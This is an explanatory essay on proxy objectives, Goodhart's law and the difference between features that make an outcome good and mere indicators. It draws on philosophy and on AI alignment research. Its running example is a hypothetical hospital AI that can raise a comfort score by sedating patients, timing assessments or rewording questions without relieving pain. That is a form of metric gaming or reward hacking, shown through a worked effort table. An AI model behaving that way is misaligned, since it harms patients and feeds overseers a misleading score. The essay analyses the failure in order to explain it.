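# Indicators and good-making features as objectives for optimising systems

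## Goals, proxies and optimisation

People who build a system to pursue a goal usually have to give it something simpler to pursue. Schools exist to educate children, for example, but education ministries work towards test scores. The simpler quantity, which the system maximises in place of the goal, is called a proxy or proxy objective. A proxy may be a good-making feature, one of the things that make an outcome good, such as a patient's freedom from pain. Or it may be only an indicator, such as a high comfort score on the patient's chart, which is evidence that the outcome is good but not part of what makes it good. In everyday use the difference is easy to miss, because both go up when a patient is doing well, but it starts to show when a system searches hard for ways to raise its score. Economists encountered the problem in the 1970s, and philosophers and AI researchers have since worked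 on it, mostly under the name of Goodhart's law.

### Optimising systems

Optimisation is choice by score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describe most of it as a variant on one pattern. There is a space of options and a function from that space to a score, and the task is to find an option that scores highly. In symbols,

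$$\underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; f(a),$$

which means: of all the actions $a$ in the set $A$, take the one that makes $f(a)$ largest. Anything that works in this way is an optimising system, or optimiser, whether it is a route planner comparing roads or a firm comparing prices. The function $f$ is its objective.

The procedure can distinguish good options from bad ones only by their value of $f$. If two routes take equally long and one passes a school as children are leaving, a planner whose objective is travel time ranks the routes equally. Designers who care about the children's safety have to include it in $f$ or remove the route past the school from $A$.

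Optimisation pressure is how widely and how hard a system searches for high-scoring options. A program that drafts ten replies to a letter and sends the highest-scoring one puts little pressure on its objective. If it drafts ten thousand, it applies more pressure and is more likely to find a strange reply that scores well for a reason nobody had in mind. Pressure also grows when the system gains new kinds of action or gets better at predicting the effects of its actions.

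All this is an idealisation. Real systems seldom find the very best option, and Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, that it is controversial to model AI systems as maximisers at all. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the formula suits someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and has clearly defined ways to send moves and receive results. A real system is part of the environment it acts on, and it may be able to interfere with the equipment that produces its score.

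Much of modern AI gets its behaviour from optimisation during training. In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward, and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the system so that actions that have led to more reward become more frequent, so whoever defines the reward decides what the training selects for.

Points in a video game can serve as a reward, but helpful answers and clear summaries have no built-in score. For such tasks, developers train a reward model. People judge many outputs, often by picking the better of two, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In this common form of training on human feedback, the objective is two steps away from the goal, because the scores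 are predictions of human approval and people can approve of a bad answer. The trained system may also search for solutions when it works on a task, so the pressure on a proxy can come from the training process, the trained system, or both.

### Why designers use proxies

The true goal is what the designers want the system to bring about, even if nobody can write it down, as is usually the case. Part of the difficulty is that many features are hard to measure. In one of Neth's examples, this is true of most of the factors that health depends on, so people count steps, which is easy. Even with better instruments, somebody would still have to decide how much each feature matters. Suppose that two features $x$ and $y$ both make outcomes better, and that the true goal is the weighted sum $\alpha x + \beta y$. A designer with no idea of the weights may use $x + y$ instead. Neth counts that as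 a proxy too, although it includes both features.

Formal work represents the true goal as a true utility function, $u$, which takes in every relevant feature of a state of the world and returns a number for how good the state is. The system instead maximises a proxy utility function, $\hat{u}$. The model fits a wide range of ethical views because, as Neth points out, the features can include fairness and justice. It also does not require one privileged set of numbers. Decision theorists normally treat $au + b$, with $a$ positive, as the same utility function as $u$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are scales for the same temperature. The model does assume that there is some correct way of trading the features off against each other. That is a large assumption where the features are the well-being of different people, but Neth sets the issue aside on the ground that proxies cause trouble even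 if the assumption holds.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that simple metrics distort the values of people who adopt them, which he calls value capture. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but thinks the distortion alone does not settle whether proxies are bad, since proxies also let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. The remaining question is when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

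Neth uses the term "proxy failure" for cases where pursuing a proxy further sets back the true goal. On a graph with optimisation power on the horizontal axis, the proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and then falls. Neth's example is an academic department that measures its research by its number of publications. At first the policy improves the department's research, and someone who looked only at this stage would call publications an excellent proxy. But the members have limited time, and the count doesn't measure originality or significance, so they start flooding journals with variations on the same paper. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

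### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for a monetary aggregate, a measure of the money in an economy, such as cash plus certain bank deposits. Each country chose the aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, writes that he would have expected some weakening after the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974. He was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. A general economic disturbance does not explain that pattern. One reason for it is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, according to a 1990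 encyclopaedia cited on a page of DAMTP, the applied mathematics department at Cambridge. If the authorities restrain one kind of deposit, banks can offer a close substitute that is not counted. Chance may also have played a part. An aggregate chosen for having the steadiest record of several would probably have looked less steady afterwards even if nobody had made it a target.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He intended this as a humorous, throwaway line, and by his own account he based it on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. He compares it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy mislead anyone planning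 the new one. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument and is rather more general. Authorities that have announced a target want to show they have met it, and they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to claim success.

The best-known version of the law came two decades later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Following him, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits her with it. In 1975, the year of the Sydney conference, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the same problem inside organisations in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While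 Hoping for B*, an article whose title has become a saying.

Goodhart's wording is about a relationship between two quantities, which tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. Strathern's is about a measure, and it omits the "tend to". Neither amounts to proxy failure, because a measure can become less informative without the true goal being worse served. When a school teaches to the test, for example, scores may become a poor guide to what its pupils know, even if the pupils know more than they did before. Much of the confusion around the law comes from treating the loss of a good measure as the same thing as harm to the goal.

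Goodhart himself has since applied the law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest records and makes it public, such as a lender's formula for scoring applicants. Later applicants can alter their recorded characteristics at a cost, and other things equal, they have most reason to alter those with the largest weights. If the statistician keeps using the original formula, every prediction comes out too high. Hennessy and Goodhart also derive a corrected formula that allows for the manipulation in advance. Within their model, it restores the predictions that honest data would have given. However, the statistician has to know what each kind of manipulation costs, and applicants still spend resources on manipulation that no longer benefits them.

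In these cases, the problem comes from people responding to a target. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also apply the law to the optimiser's own search, which can cause the same problem without anyone gaming the target. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on a forum that hosts much of this discussion, says that when a proxy for some value becomes the target of optimisation pressure, it will stop being a good proxy. Its example is the Soviet story of a factory that was graded on the number of shoes it produced and began making large numbers of tiny ones. Scott Garrabrant has distinguished four variants of the law by how the proxy and the goal diverge.

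Goodhart's law is too strong as a universal statement, and Goodhart's own wording, "tend to", is safer. Neth observes that one state of the world sometimes maximises both the proxy and the true utility, in which case no amount of optimising the proxy does harm. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe recent attempts to state formally when optimising a proxy serves or harms an unknown intended goal.

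### Pain relief on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of pain relief on a ward. The hospital's true goal is for the patients to be comfortable and alert. For simplicity, assume that only these two features make an outcome good. A patient who is in pain is worse off, and so is one who is free of pain but too drowsy to talk to visitors or follow what the doctor is telling her.

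Nobody can observe comfort directly, so the ward charts a comfort score for every patient, with a higher score standing for more comfort. For years, patients with high scores have generally been comfortable, because the staff had little reason to do anything except treat pain and write down what they found. The hospital therefore sets the system to maximise the scores on the chart.

The system can raise the score in several ways. It can find out what hurts and choose a drug and dose that relieve the patient's pain and leave her clear-headed. It can sedate her, in which case she will feel less pain and lie quietly, and whoever fills in the chart will probably give her a high score, but she will not be alert. Or it can influence the scoring, for instance by timing every assessment for the hour after a dose, when pain is lowest, or by rewording the question that patients answer. The score then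 goes up, but the patient feels the same as before.

With a better instrument, the hospital might have told the system to maximise the patients' comfort itself. That objective would also have been a proxy, because it leaves out alertness, but comfort is part of what makes the outcome good, whereas the score has only been correlated with a good outcome. Does this difference matter once a system optimises hard?

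## What makes an outcome good and what only shows it

Comfort and high comfort scores have gone together on the ward for years, so past cases might show that both predict a good outcome equally well. But only comfort explains why the outcome was good. If a relative asks why the patient had a good afternoon, "she was free of pain" answers the question. The nine on her chart is evidence that the afternoon was good, but it didn't make the afternoon good.

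### Good-making features

A good-making feature is a feature in virtue of which an outcome is good, wholly or in part. "In virtue of" means that the feature explains the goodness, and explanation, unlike correlation, runs in one direction. For example, a patient's freedom from pain explains why her afternoon was good, and not the reverse. "In part" allows an outcome to have several good-making features, and to have one while being bad on the whole. If a patient dies, for instance, her freedom from pain still counts in favour of the outcome.

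The term "good-making" comes from the philosopher C. D. Broad. G. E. Moore had argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is a simple property that cannot be defined, and that it differs in kind from natural properties such as pleasantness. In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, Broad wrote that he could not find a satisfactory account of that difference in Moore's writings. He suspected Moore had noticed that the goodness of an experience depends on its other characteristics. Broad argued that an experience's goodness is never an ultimate fact about it. It is always reasonable to ask what makes the experience good, and the answer will name some non-ethical characteristic, which he called "good-making". His examples include pleasantness and a sorrowful awareness of somebody else's distress, so an experience can have a good-making feature without being pleasant.

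Broad points out that this dependence is unlike dependence in geometry. The further properties of a circle can be deduced from its definition and Euclid's axioms, but nobody can deduce in that way that delight at another person's pain is bad. A list of good-making features therefore has to come from ethical judgement rather than from studying the word "good", and people's judgements differ.

W. D. Ross makes a related point about right action in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). Someone who claims that it is right to do whatever has the best consequences is stating the ground of rightness, the characteristic that entails that an act is right, and does not think he is explaining what "right" means. Likewise, a person who calls comfort good-making is not claiming that "good" means "comfortable". Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, speaks loosely of right-making and wrong-making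 factors and notes considerable debate about which factors count. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, separates right-making characteristics from decision procedures.

After the Second World War, Oxford philosophers looked for the same structure in everyday evaluation. Urmson's *On Grading* (1950) compared calling a thing good with sorting apples into grades. The grader labels an apple because of its other features, but the label does not mean that the apple has those features. R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), put the point as a requirement of consistency. We cannot call St Francis a good man and also say that another man in exactly the same circumstances might have behaved exactly as he did and differed from him only in not being good.

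Hare's requirement, which philosophers call supervenience, is only that two things cannot differ in goodness alone. Two wards alike in every other respect must be equally good, but "every other respect" includes the colour of the curtains as well as the patients' pain. Jonathan Dancy uses a narrower relation, resultance, which holds between a thing's goodness and just those features that make it good. He distinguishes these features from the conditions under which they count. For example, a promise gives someone a reason to act, and the absence of duress is a condition for it to do so rather than a second reason.

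Metaphysicians now call such relations grounding. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first, as a shirt is red in virtue of being scarlet. A good-making feature grounds the goodness of an outcome.

"Because" can also mean that one good thing gets its value from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a conversation about helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Each thing derives its value from the next, until the conversation reaches something that is good in its own right, meaning that its value does not come from some other good thing. Even something good in its own right has good-making features. A pleasant experience, for example, may be good in its own right and still be good in virtue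 of being pleasant.

Some philosophers use "good-making" more broadly, for causes. In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, in the Gifford Archives, G. H. von Wright applies it to the sharpness of a carving knife. He notes that sharpness is one cause of a smooth cut, but only contingently, and that this may not hold for some materials. He treats the link between cutting smoothly and being a good knife as logical, given that the user wants smooth slices. On the stricter definition, only the smooth cutting is good-making.

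In *Three Theories of Goodness*, in the Gifford Archives, Brand Blanshard credits Broad with a convenient term but objects that Moore's theory separates goodness too sharply from the characteristics that make things good. He holds that happiness is itself a kind of goodness, and that no one can find a separate quality of goodness in addition to it. If he is right, comfort is even closer to goodness than Broad supposed, but his argument gives no reason to think the comfort score is any closer.

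### Indicators

An indicator is a feature that is evidence that an outcome is good but is not part of what makes it good. Evidence has its usual sense here. A feature $I$ is evidence for goodness, $G$, if learning that $I$ is present should raise one's confidence in $G$:

$$P(G \mid I) > P(G).$$

Good-making features normally satisfy this inequality too, so no amount of data can separate the two kinds of feature by this test. The second half of the definition has to separate them. The strength of the evidence doesn't distinguish them either. If a monitor had a lamp that lit up when, and only when, a patient was free of pain, the lamp would be a perfect indicator, but its light would not make her any better off.

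A good indicator has what Bradley (1998), in *Extrinsic value*, calls signatory value. Dussault (2014) reports in *Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value* that this is the value a thing has "because of what it signifies". It is a kind of extrinsic value, which a thing has through its relation to something else. Bradley distinguishes it from instrumental value, which a thing has through what it causes, and contributive value, which a thing has as part of a valuable whole.

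The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test. If the results show that a patient is in good health, people may call them good, although they are not a means to her health. This kind of value only reflects the value of something else, so it does not add to the value in the world. If the patients in two wards are equally comfortable and alert, a ward with excellent charts is no better for its patients than one whose charts are missing.

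Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a similar distinction in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s. If medicine defines angina, in the old sense of a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus is what Wittgenstein calls a criterion of the disease. An inflamed throat is a symptom, because doctors have learned from experience that it accompanies the disease. He added that in practice people often cannot say which of two phenomena is the criterion without making an arbitrary decision. Symptoms in this sense are related to a disease much as indicators are related to a good outcome. The match between criteria and good-making features is less close, because Wittgenstein was writing about the meaning of words, and what makes an outcome good need not be part of what "good" means.

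Economists face this question when they measure how well people are doing. Partha Dasgupta separates the constituents of well-being, such as health, happiness and freedom, from its determinants, such as food, shelter and clean water. A statistician can try to track well-being through either, and the determinants are often easier to count. But a country with full granaries may still have hungry people if the food does not reach them.

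### Why features go together with goodness

Determinants are causes, and causes are only one kind of indicator. A feature may go with a good outcome for any of four reasons.

| Class | Example from the ward | Why it goes with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent | Freedom from pain | The outcome is good partly in virtue of it |
| Cause | A suitable dose of a suitable drug | It relieves the patient's pain |
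| Effect | A relaxed face, or an honest high score | The patient's comfort produces it |
| Correlate with a shared cause | A tidy linen cupboard | Having enough nurses on the shift produces both |

Only the constituents of an outcome are good-making, but other features can be evidence that it is good. An inspector could reasonably glance at the linen cupboard, for example, because when there are enough nurses, somebody has time to fold the sheets and somebody answers the bell when a dose wears off. A tidy cupboard is therefore evidence of patients' comfort, even though neither affects the other.

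A single feature can belong to several of these classes. Alertness is a constituent of a good outcome on the ward, and it is also a cause of comfort, because an alert patient can tell the nurse when her pain returns. The comfort score is an effect of comfort if the staff record it honestly, and it also becomes a cause of comfort later in the day if doctors use it to adjust the next dose. Two features can also correlate without any of these relationships, for example by chance in a short record or because of how someone selected the cases.

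Ranking outcomes, or scoring how good each one is, does not preserve these differences. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises this problem for AI systems that try to infer people's values from their behaviour. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she does not want the flu. A utility function can record that she values both having the vaccine and staying well, but not that she values the vaccine because she values staying well. A system that sees her choose the vaccine might conclude that she finds it rewarding in itself.

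De Font-Reaulx proposes to keep the two sources of value separate. Let $V(o)$ be the total value that a person places on an outcome $o$, and let $r(o)$ be the value she places on it for itself. If $o$ bears causally on other outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where the impact on $x_i$ is the expected value with respect to $x_i$ if $o$ occurs, minus the expected value if it does not. Suppose that Miriam gives the flu a value of −100 and staying well a value of 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5. Her expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so the impact is 15. Since $r(o)$ is zero, all of the vaccine's value comes from the flu it may prevent. If she believed herself immune already, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

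The formula describes what a person values, and people can be wrong about what is good, but it shows where each class of feature would fit. Constituents get their value through $r$, and causes get theirs through the impact terms. The value assigned to effects and shared-cause correlates depends on the method of calculation. A favourable test result makes good health more probable, so a calculation from ordinary conditional probabilities would count the value of that health towards the value of the result. De Font-Reaulx's fuller version avoids this by treating $o$ as a hypothetical intervention, which leaves the probabilities of its causes unchanged, so the result gets no value from the health that produced it.

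### Varying one feature at a time

To find out which of two features makes an outcome good, we can hold one fixed, vary the other and ask whether the outcome's value changes. Suppose a clerk copies a patient's score of eight as a three. If nobody acts on the mistake, the patient's afternoon was just as good. Now suppose two alert patients both have a score of eight, but one is comfortable and the other is in pain and doesn't mention it. The second is worse off despite having the same score, so the outcome's value depends on comfort rather than on the score.

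Smiles and happiness can likewise occur without each other. A waiter may smile through a miserable shift, and a woman whose face is paralysed may be delighted by a visit from her son. Making the waiter's smile wider does not improve his evening, while cheering him up would improve it even if his face stayed the same. A smile often cheers up other people, but then it is a cause of their happiness, so a careful test would hold their happiness fixed as well as his.

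The condition about the clerk's mistake has the same purpose. A wrong score could easily lead a nurse to change a dose, and the patient's comfort would change along with her score. To test the score itself, we have to suppose that the mistake has no further consequences. This is easy to imagine but often hard to arrange on a real ward, which is one reason the test is a thought experiment. People taking the test have to make a judgement of value, which an experiment that measured only scores could not supply.

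According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore had proposed the more drastic procedure of asking which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". But isolation removes a thing's relations to everything else, and some people value things for those relations. Dussault collects cases from the literature, among them a species valued for its rarity and a wilderness valued because people have left it alone. A species cannot be rare in a world that contains nothing to compare it with. Varying one feature avoids this problem. For example, one can imagine two forests that differ only in that people planted one of them, and ask whether the wild one is better.

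Even so, the test can show that an object's history matters to someone without showing which thing has the value. One of Dussault's examples is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer would not accept an identical dress in exchange, so the dress's history matters to her. She may value the dress for its own sake because of that history, as Dussault thinks possible, or it may matter only through its connection with Diana. Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that the dress cannot have value as an end.

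It also cannot show which feature makes an outcome good when the features cannot vary separately. If an all-knowing observer would judge a patient to be free of pain exactly when she is, there is no possible case in which she has one feature without the other. People can still see that the judgement would be true because she is free of pain, and that her afternoon is good for the same reason. A good-making feature explains why an outcome is good, and variation is only evidence of that relation.

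Careful people can also change their minds about the result. Moore once imagined two worlds that no conscious being would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and judged it better that the beautiful one should exist. Blanshard's chapter in the Gifford Archives recounts that Moore later found no ground for choosing either, since beauty without any observer no longer seemed to him to make a world better. Blanshard agrees, and concludes that value requires consciousness.

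### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to herself to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She is actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her head, and once inside she does not know it. Nozick asks whether she would do well to plug in for life, and he expects most people to refuse. He suggests that they want to do certain things, not merely to experience doing them. He also suggests that they want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has spent her life in a tank is neither courageous nor kind.

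The story becomes a clean test when we compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside but differ in their contact with reality, one in the world and one in the tank. In 1912, Moore made a rougher comparison between a world containing only pleasure and a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. He found it absurd to prefer the first. Nozick's case is sharper because the two lives contain equal pleasure, so any difference in value must come from something else.

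Theories of well-being disagree about whether there is a difference. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, so they must count the two lives as equally good for the people who live them. On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. If she wants to write a novel, she gets what she wants only outside the tank, even if she is convinced inside it that she has written one. Other philosophers accept a list of goods. William Frankena's long list, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes at least certain kinds of pleasure, but also friendship and true opinions, which the tank does not supply.

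The disagreement can be described as one about how to classify the features of a life. If someone takes pleasure in having a close friend, a hedonist counts the pleasure as a constituent of a good life and the friend as a cause of that pleasure. A desire theorist counts the friendship as the constituent if the person wants it, and her pleasure in it as an effect unless she wants that too. On Frankena's list, both can be constituents. The hedonist, the desire theorist and Frankena could agree on every fact about the friendship and how pleasant it is, and still disagree about which feature makes the life good.

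Refusing to plug into the experience machine is weaker evidence against hedonism than it first appears. Someone may refuse because she expects the machine to break down, or because her children need her, and neither reason bears on how good her life in the machine would be. A fairer test is to describe two finished lives, one in the machine and one outside it, and ask which went better. Many people will still choose the real one. A hedonist can reply that real friends have generally been a more dependable source of pleasure than imaginary ones, so people have learned to care about real friendship for its own sake. If this is right, these people are mistaking an indicator for a good-making feature, but if it is wrong, the hedonist has left out a good-making feature. Both explanations predict the same choice, so the thought experiment alone cannot decide between them.

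### Is everything a proxy?

People who have watched many targets go wrong sometimes conclude that every feature anyone can name is only a proxy for the real good. On this view, comfort and the comfort score are both proxies and differ only in degree.

This view is appealing partly because it confuses a thing with the ways of finding out about it. Every measurement of pain is an indicator, whether a number on a chart or a grimace, and the words "free of pain" are not themselves freedom from pain. But a doctor who says that the patient's freedom from pain made the afternoon good is referring to the patient's condition. Her claim would be true or false even if nobody had measured anything.

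The view also has trouble explaining where value comes from. If comfort is good only because it indicates or produces some further good, we still need to explain why that further good is good. In a passage that de Font-Reaulx quotes, David Hume describes a man who exercises to keep his health, and who wants his health because sickness is painful. If someone asks why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. People may disagree with Hume about where the questions stop, but something must be good in itself for other things to be good as signs of it or means to it.

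A more modest version of the objection is that "comfort" is too vague to name what matters. The word is vague, since nobody can say exactly when mild discomfort becomes pain. But "smooth" is vague too, and von Wright observes that the goodness of his knife is exactly as vague as the smoothness of its cut. Vagueness in a good-making feature makes it unclear in some cases whether an outcome is good, but it does not turn the feature into evidence of something else.

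The slogan is right about comfort in one sense, since a hospital that maximised comfort alone would be using it as a proxy. But a feature can be both a proxy and good-making, because "proxy" describes how somebody uses the feature and "good-making" describes how it is related to goodness. The slogan is also right that a doctor or a machine can learn about a patient's pain only through evidence, but it does not follow that the pain itself is more evidence.

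The distinction does not depend on a particular theory of value, although sorting features into the four classes does. The ward example assumes that alertness is good in itself, whereas a hedonist would count it as a cause of pleasant conversations. But anyone who thinks that some outcomes are good can ask what makes them good. Even Hare, who held that moral judgements prescribe and do not simply describe, insisted that people call things good because of their other features. A sceptic who doubts that anything is really good can still apply the distinction to the designers' goal, and ask which features satisfy the goal and which only show that something has satisfied it.

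The definitions also allow for theories that trace value to human attitudes. Dussault discusses the view that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of approval. Its defenders can accept that a beautiful sunset would have no value if nobody could respond to it, but they would say that its natural properties make it valuable, not the response. Whether human approval can itself make an outcome good is a separate question. Dancy thinks that a feature may count in favour of one outcome and against another. If so, people have to identify good-making features case by case, but they are still identifying what makes each outcome good.

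The theories of value discussed here differ on whether alertness, friendship and knowledge make an outcome good, but none gives any weight to the score written on a patient's chart. Hospital staff can therefore know that the score is an indicator without first settling what well-being is.

In some activities, a number constitutes success. A football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Changing the number of goals can change the winner even if the standard of play stays the same, but a losing team would still lose if it played far more beautifully without changing the score. The scoreboard is only evidence of who won, because it can show the wrong number of goals.

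The same result can settle one question and only be evidence about another. The goals scored in a match determine who won, but they only indicate which team is better, because a weak side can win through a lucky bounce. Likewise, if the rules of an examination set the pass mark at fifty, a valid mark of fifty or more makes a candidate pass. But if a patient wants to know whether her new doctor can recognise a dangerous drug reaction, the same mark is only an indicator.

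## Why acting on an indicator can leave the good behind

A patient choosing between two newly qualified doctors has reason to prefer the one with the higher examination mark. But she would be no safer if the examiners regraded her own doctor's paper more generously. The mark helps predict how good a doctor is, but raising it does not by itself make the doctor better. The same is true of the comfort score on the ward.

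### Observing a feature and setting it

Past records show how often outcomes were good when an indicator was present. Someone who plans to raise the indicator needs a different number, which is how often outcomes will be good after somebody has made it present. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the two quantities as

$$P(G \mid I) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid \mathrm{do}(I)),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(I)$ means that someone sets $I$ from outside, whatever would otherwise have determined it. Setting a feature in this way is called an intervention.

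The tidy linen cupboard shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that half the shifts on a ward have enough nurses. On those shifts the cupboard is tidy nine times in ten, and a patient is comfortable nine times in ten. On short-staffed shifts the cupboard is tidy one time in ten and a patient is comfortable four times in ten. Tidiness and comfort have no other connection. Nine in ten of the shifts with a tidy cupboard are then well staffed, so the chance that a patient is comfortable on such a shift is

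$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85.$$

When the cupboard is untidy, the same calculation gives 0.45. A manager who sees this gap might send a porter to fold the sheets on every shift. But the porter does not change the number of nurses, so the chance of comfort is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$, the same as the average before he arrived. The ward has also lost an indicator, because an inspector who looks in the cupboard can no longer tell which shifts are short of nurses.

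More records of the same kind would have made the manager's estimate of 0.85 more precise, but they would not have shown him the effect of tidying. To estimate that, he would have had to have the porter tidy on randomly chosen shifts and compare the patients, or know enough about the ward to see that sheets do not relieve pain.

### Raising each kind of feature

How raising a feature affects the good depends on which of the four classes the feature belongs to. Raising a constituent, by definition, makes the outcome better in that respect. If a patient is in less pain, her outcome is better in that respect, however the staff reduced the pain. It may be worse in another respect, as when a sedative makes her less alert, but that is the separate problem of an objective that includes only some of what matters.

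Increasing a cause of some good can produce more of that good. A suitable dose of a painkiller relieves pain whether a nurse gives it out of kindness or to meet a target. But the rest of the causal chain has to be in place. Extra morphine in the ward's drug cabinet helps nobody if no nurse is free to give it, and a second dose adds little for a patient who is already comfortable. The method used to increase the cause can also have side effects.

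An effect of the good can rise because the good has risen or because something else has raised it. A patient's face relaxes when her pain goes away, but a muscle relaxant can also relax it without relieving the pain. Raising an effect can even do harm if someone relies on it to judge the good. If a clerk inflates the comfort score of a patient in pain, the doctors may reduce her painkillers.

An indicator that correlates with the good only because the two share a cause has no influence on the good. The hospital can improve the cupboard by hiring nurses, which acts on the shared cause and so also benefits patients, or by sending the porter to work on the cupboard directly, which doesn't. Both actions satisfy an instruction to "improve the cupboard", and sending the porter costs less than hiring nurses.

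### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Intervention is one of several ways a proxy and a goal can diverge. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these into four variants, expanding Garrabrant's earlier list.

| Variant | What separates the proxy from the goal |
|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing errors that happen to raise the score |
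| Extremal | Very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship does not hold |
| Causal | The optimiser's own intervention changes the relationship |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with different goals, exploits the proxy |

The regressional and extremal variants can occur through selection alone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a decision-maker called the regulator cannot observe the goal value $G(s)$ of a state $s$, so he allows only states whose measured value $M(s)$ is at least $c$. A health authority does this if it sends patients only to wards with an average comfort score of at least seven. The authority changes nothing on any ward, but the wards it selects may still be worse than their scores suggest, because some scored well by luck and others by treating an unusual group of patients.

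Once the regulator intervenes, the causal structure matters. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of the causal variant, all of which can occur on the ward. In the bluntest, metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Another is intervention on an intermediary, a step between the goal and the measure. If comfort affects the score only through what patients tell the nurse, coaching patients in what to say stops the score from depending on comfort. The score may then rise even if comfort has not changed.

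The remaining form is intervention on a shared cause, which can do good. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher's students take two tests with correlated scores. If she trains general test-taking skills, both scores may rise, but this removes one of the reasons they varied together, so their correlation will probably weaken. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall outcome need not be worse than with no optimisation, but that optimising further based on the measure can be counterproductive.

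This can happen even when the regulator is well informed. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be correct for the landscape as it is, but if he builds enough windmills in one place, they will slow the wind there and the model will no longer apply.

In the adversarial variant, somebody else's actions separate the proxy from the goal. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Breeding had not mattered before the reward, so nobody counting dead cobras had any reason to allow for it. Manheim and Garrabrant model such behaviour as an additional cause of the measure that was constant, or that nobody observed, until the reward gave people a reason to change it. Recording on the hospital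 ward is a cause of this kind. While staff simply wrote down what they found, the effort they put into raising scores by other means was constant at zero.

An adversary does not need a reward from the regulator. Suppose a drug company knows that the hospital will adopt whichever pain protocol scores highest. The company can propose only protocols in which its own drug happens to inflate the score, so that the hospital's choice favours the company. The company has then used selection rather than intervention. The fact that an indicator can rise without the good therefore explains the causal variant and the many adversarial cases in which an agent interferes with the indicator. Regressional and extremal failures, and adversarial cases built on them, need other explanations.

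An optimiser can also create its own adversary. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of options is bound to include some that behave as adversarial strategies. They suggest that the variants tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, a designer who has dealt with measurement error may not meet the causal problem until the system improves.

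### Ten units of effort

Suppose the pain-relief system has ten units of effort to divide between two activities. A unit spent on treatment adds 1 to comfort and 1 to the comfort score. A unit spent on recording, which includes choosing when to assess patients and how to word the question, adds 3 to the score and nothing to comfort.

| Treatment | Recording | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
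| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

A system that maximises comfort spends everything on treatment and reaches a score of 10. If it maximises the score instead, it moves everything from treatment to recording, because each unit moved adds 2 points. The ward then gets its best possible score, but comfort does not improve. The optimisation has worked as intended, and a less effective system that found only the middle row would have left the patients more comfortable.

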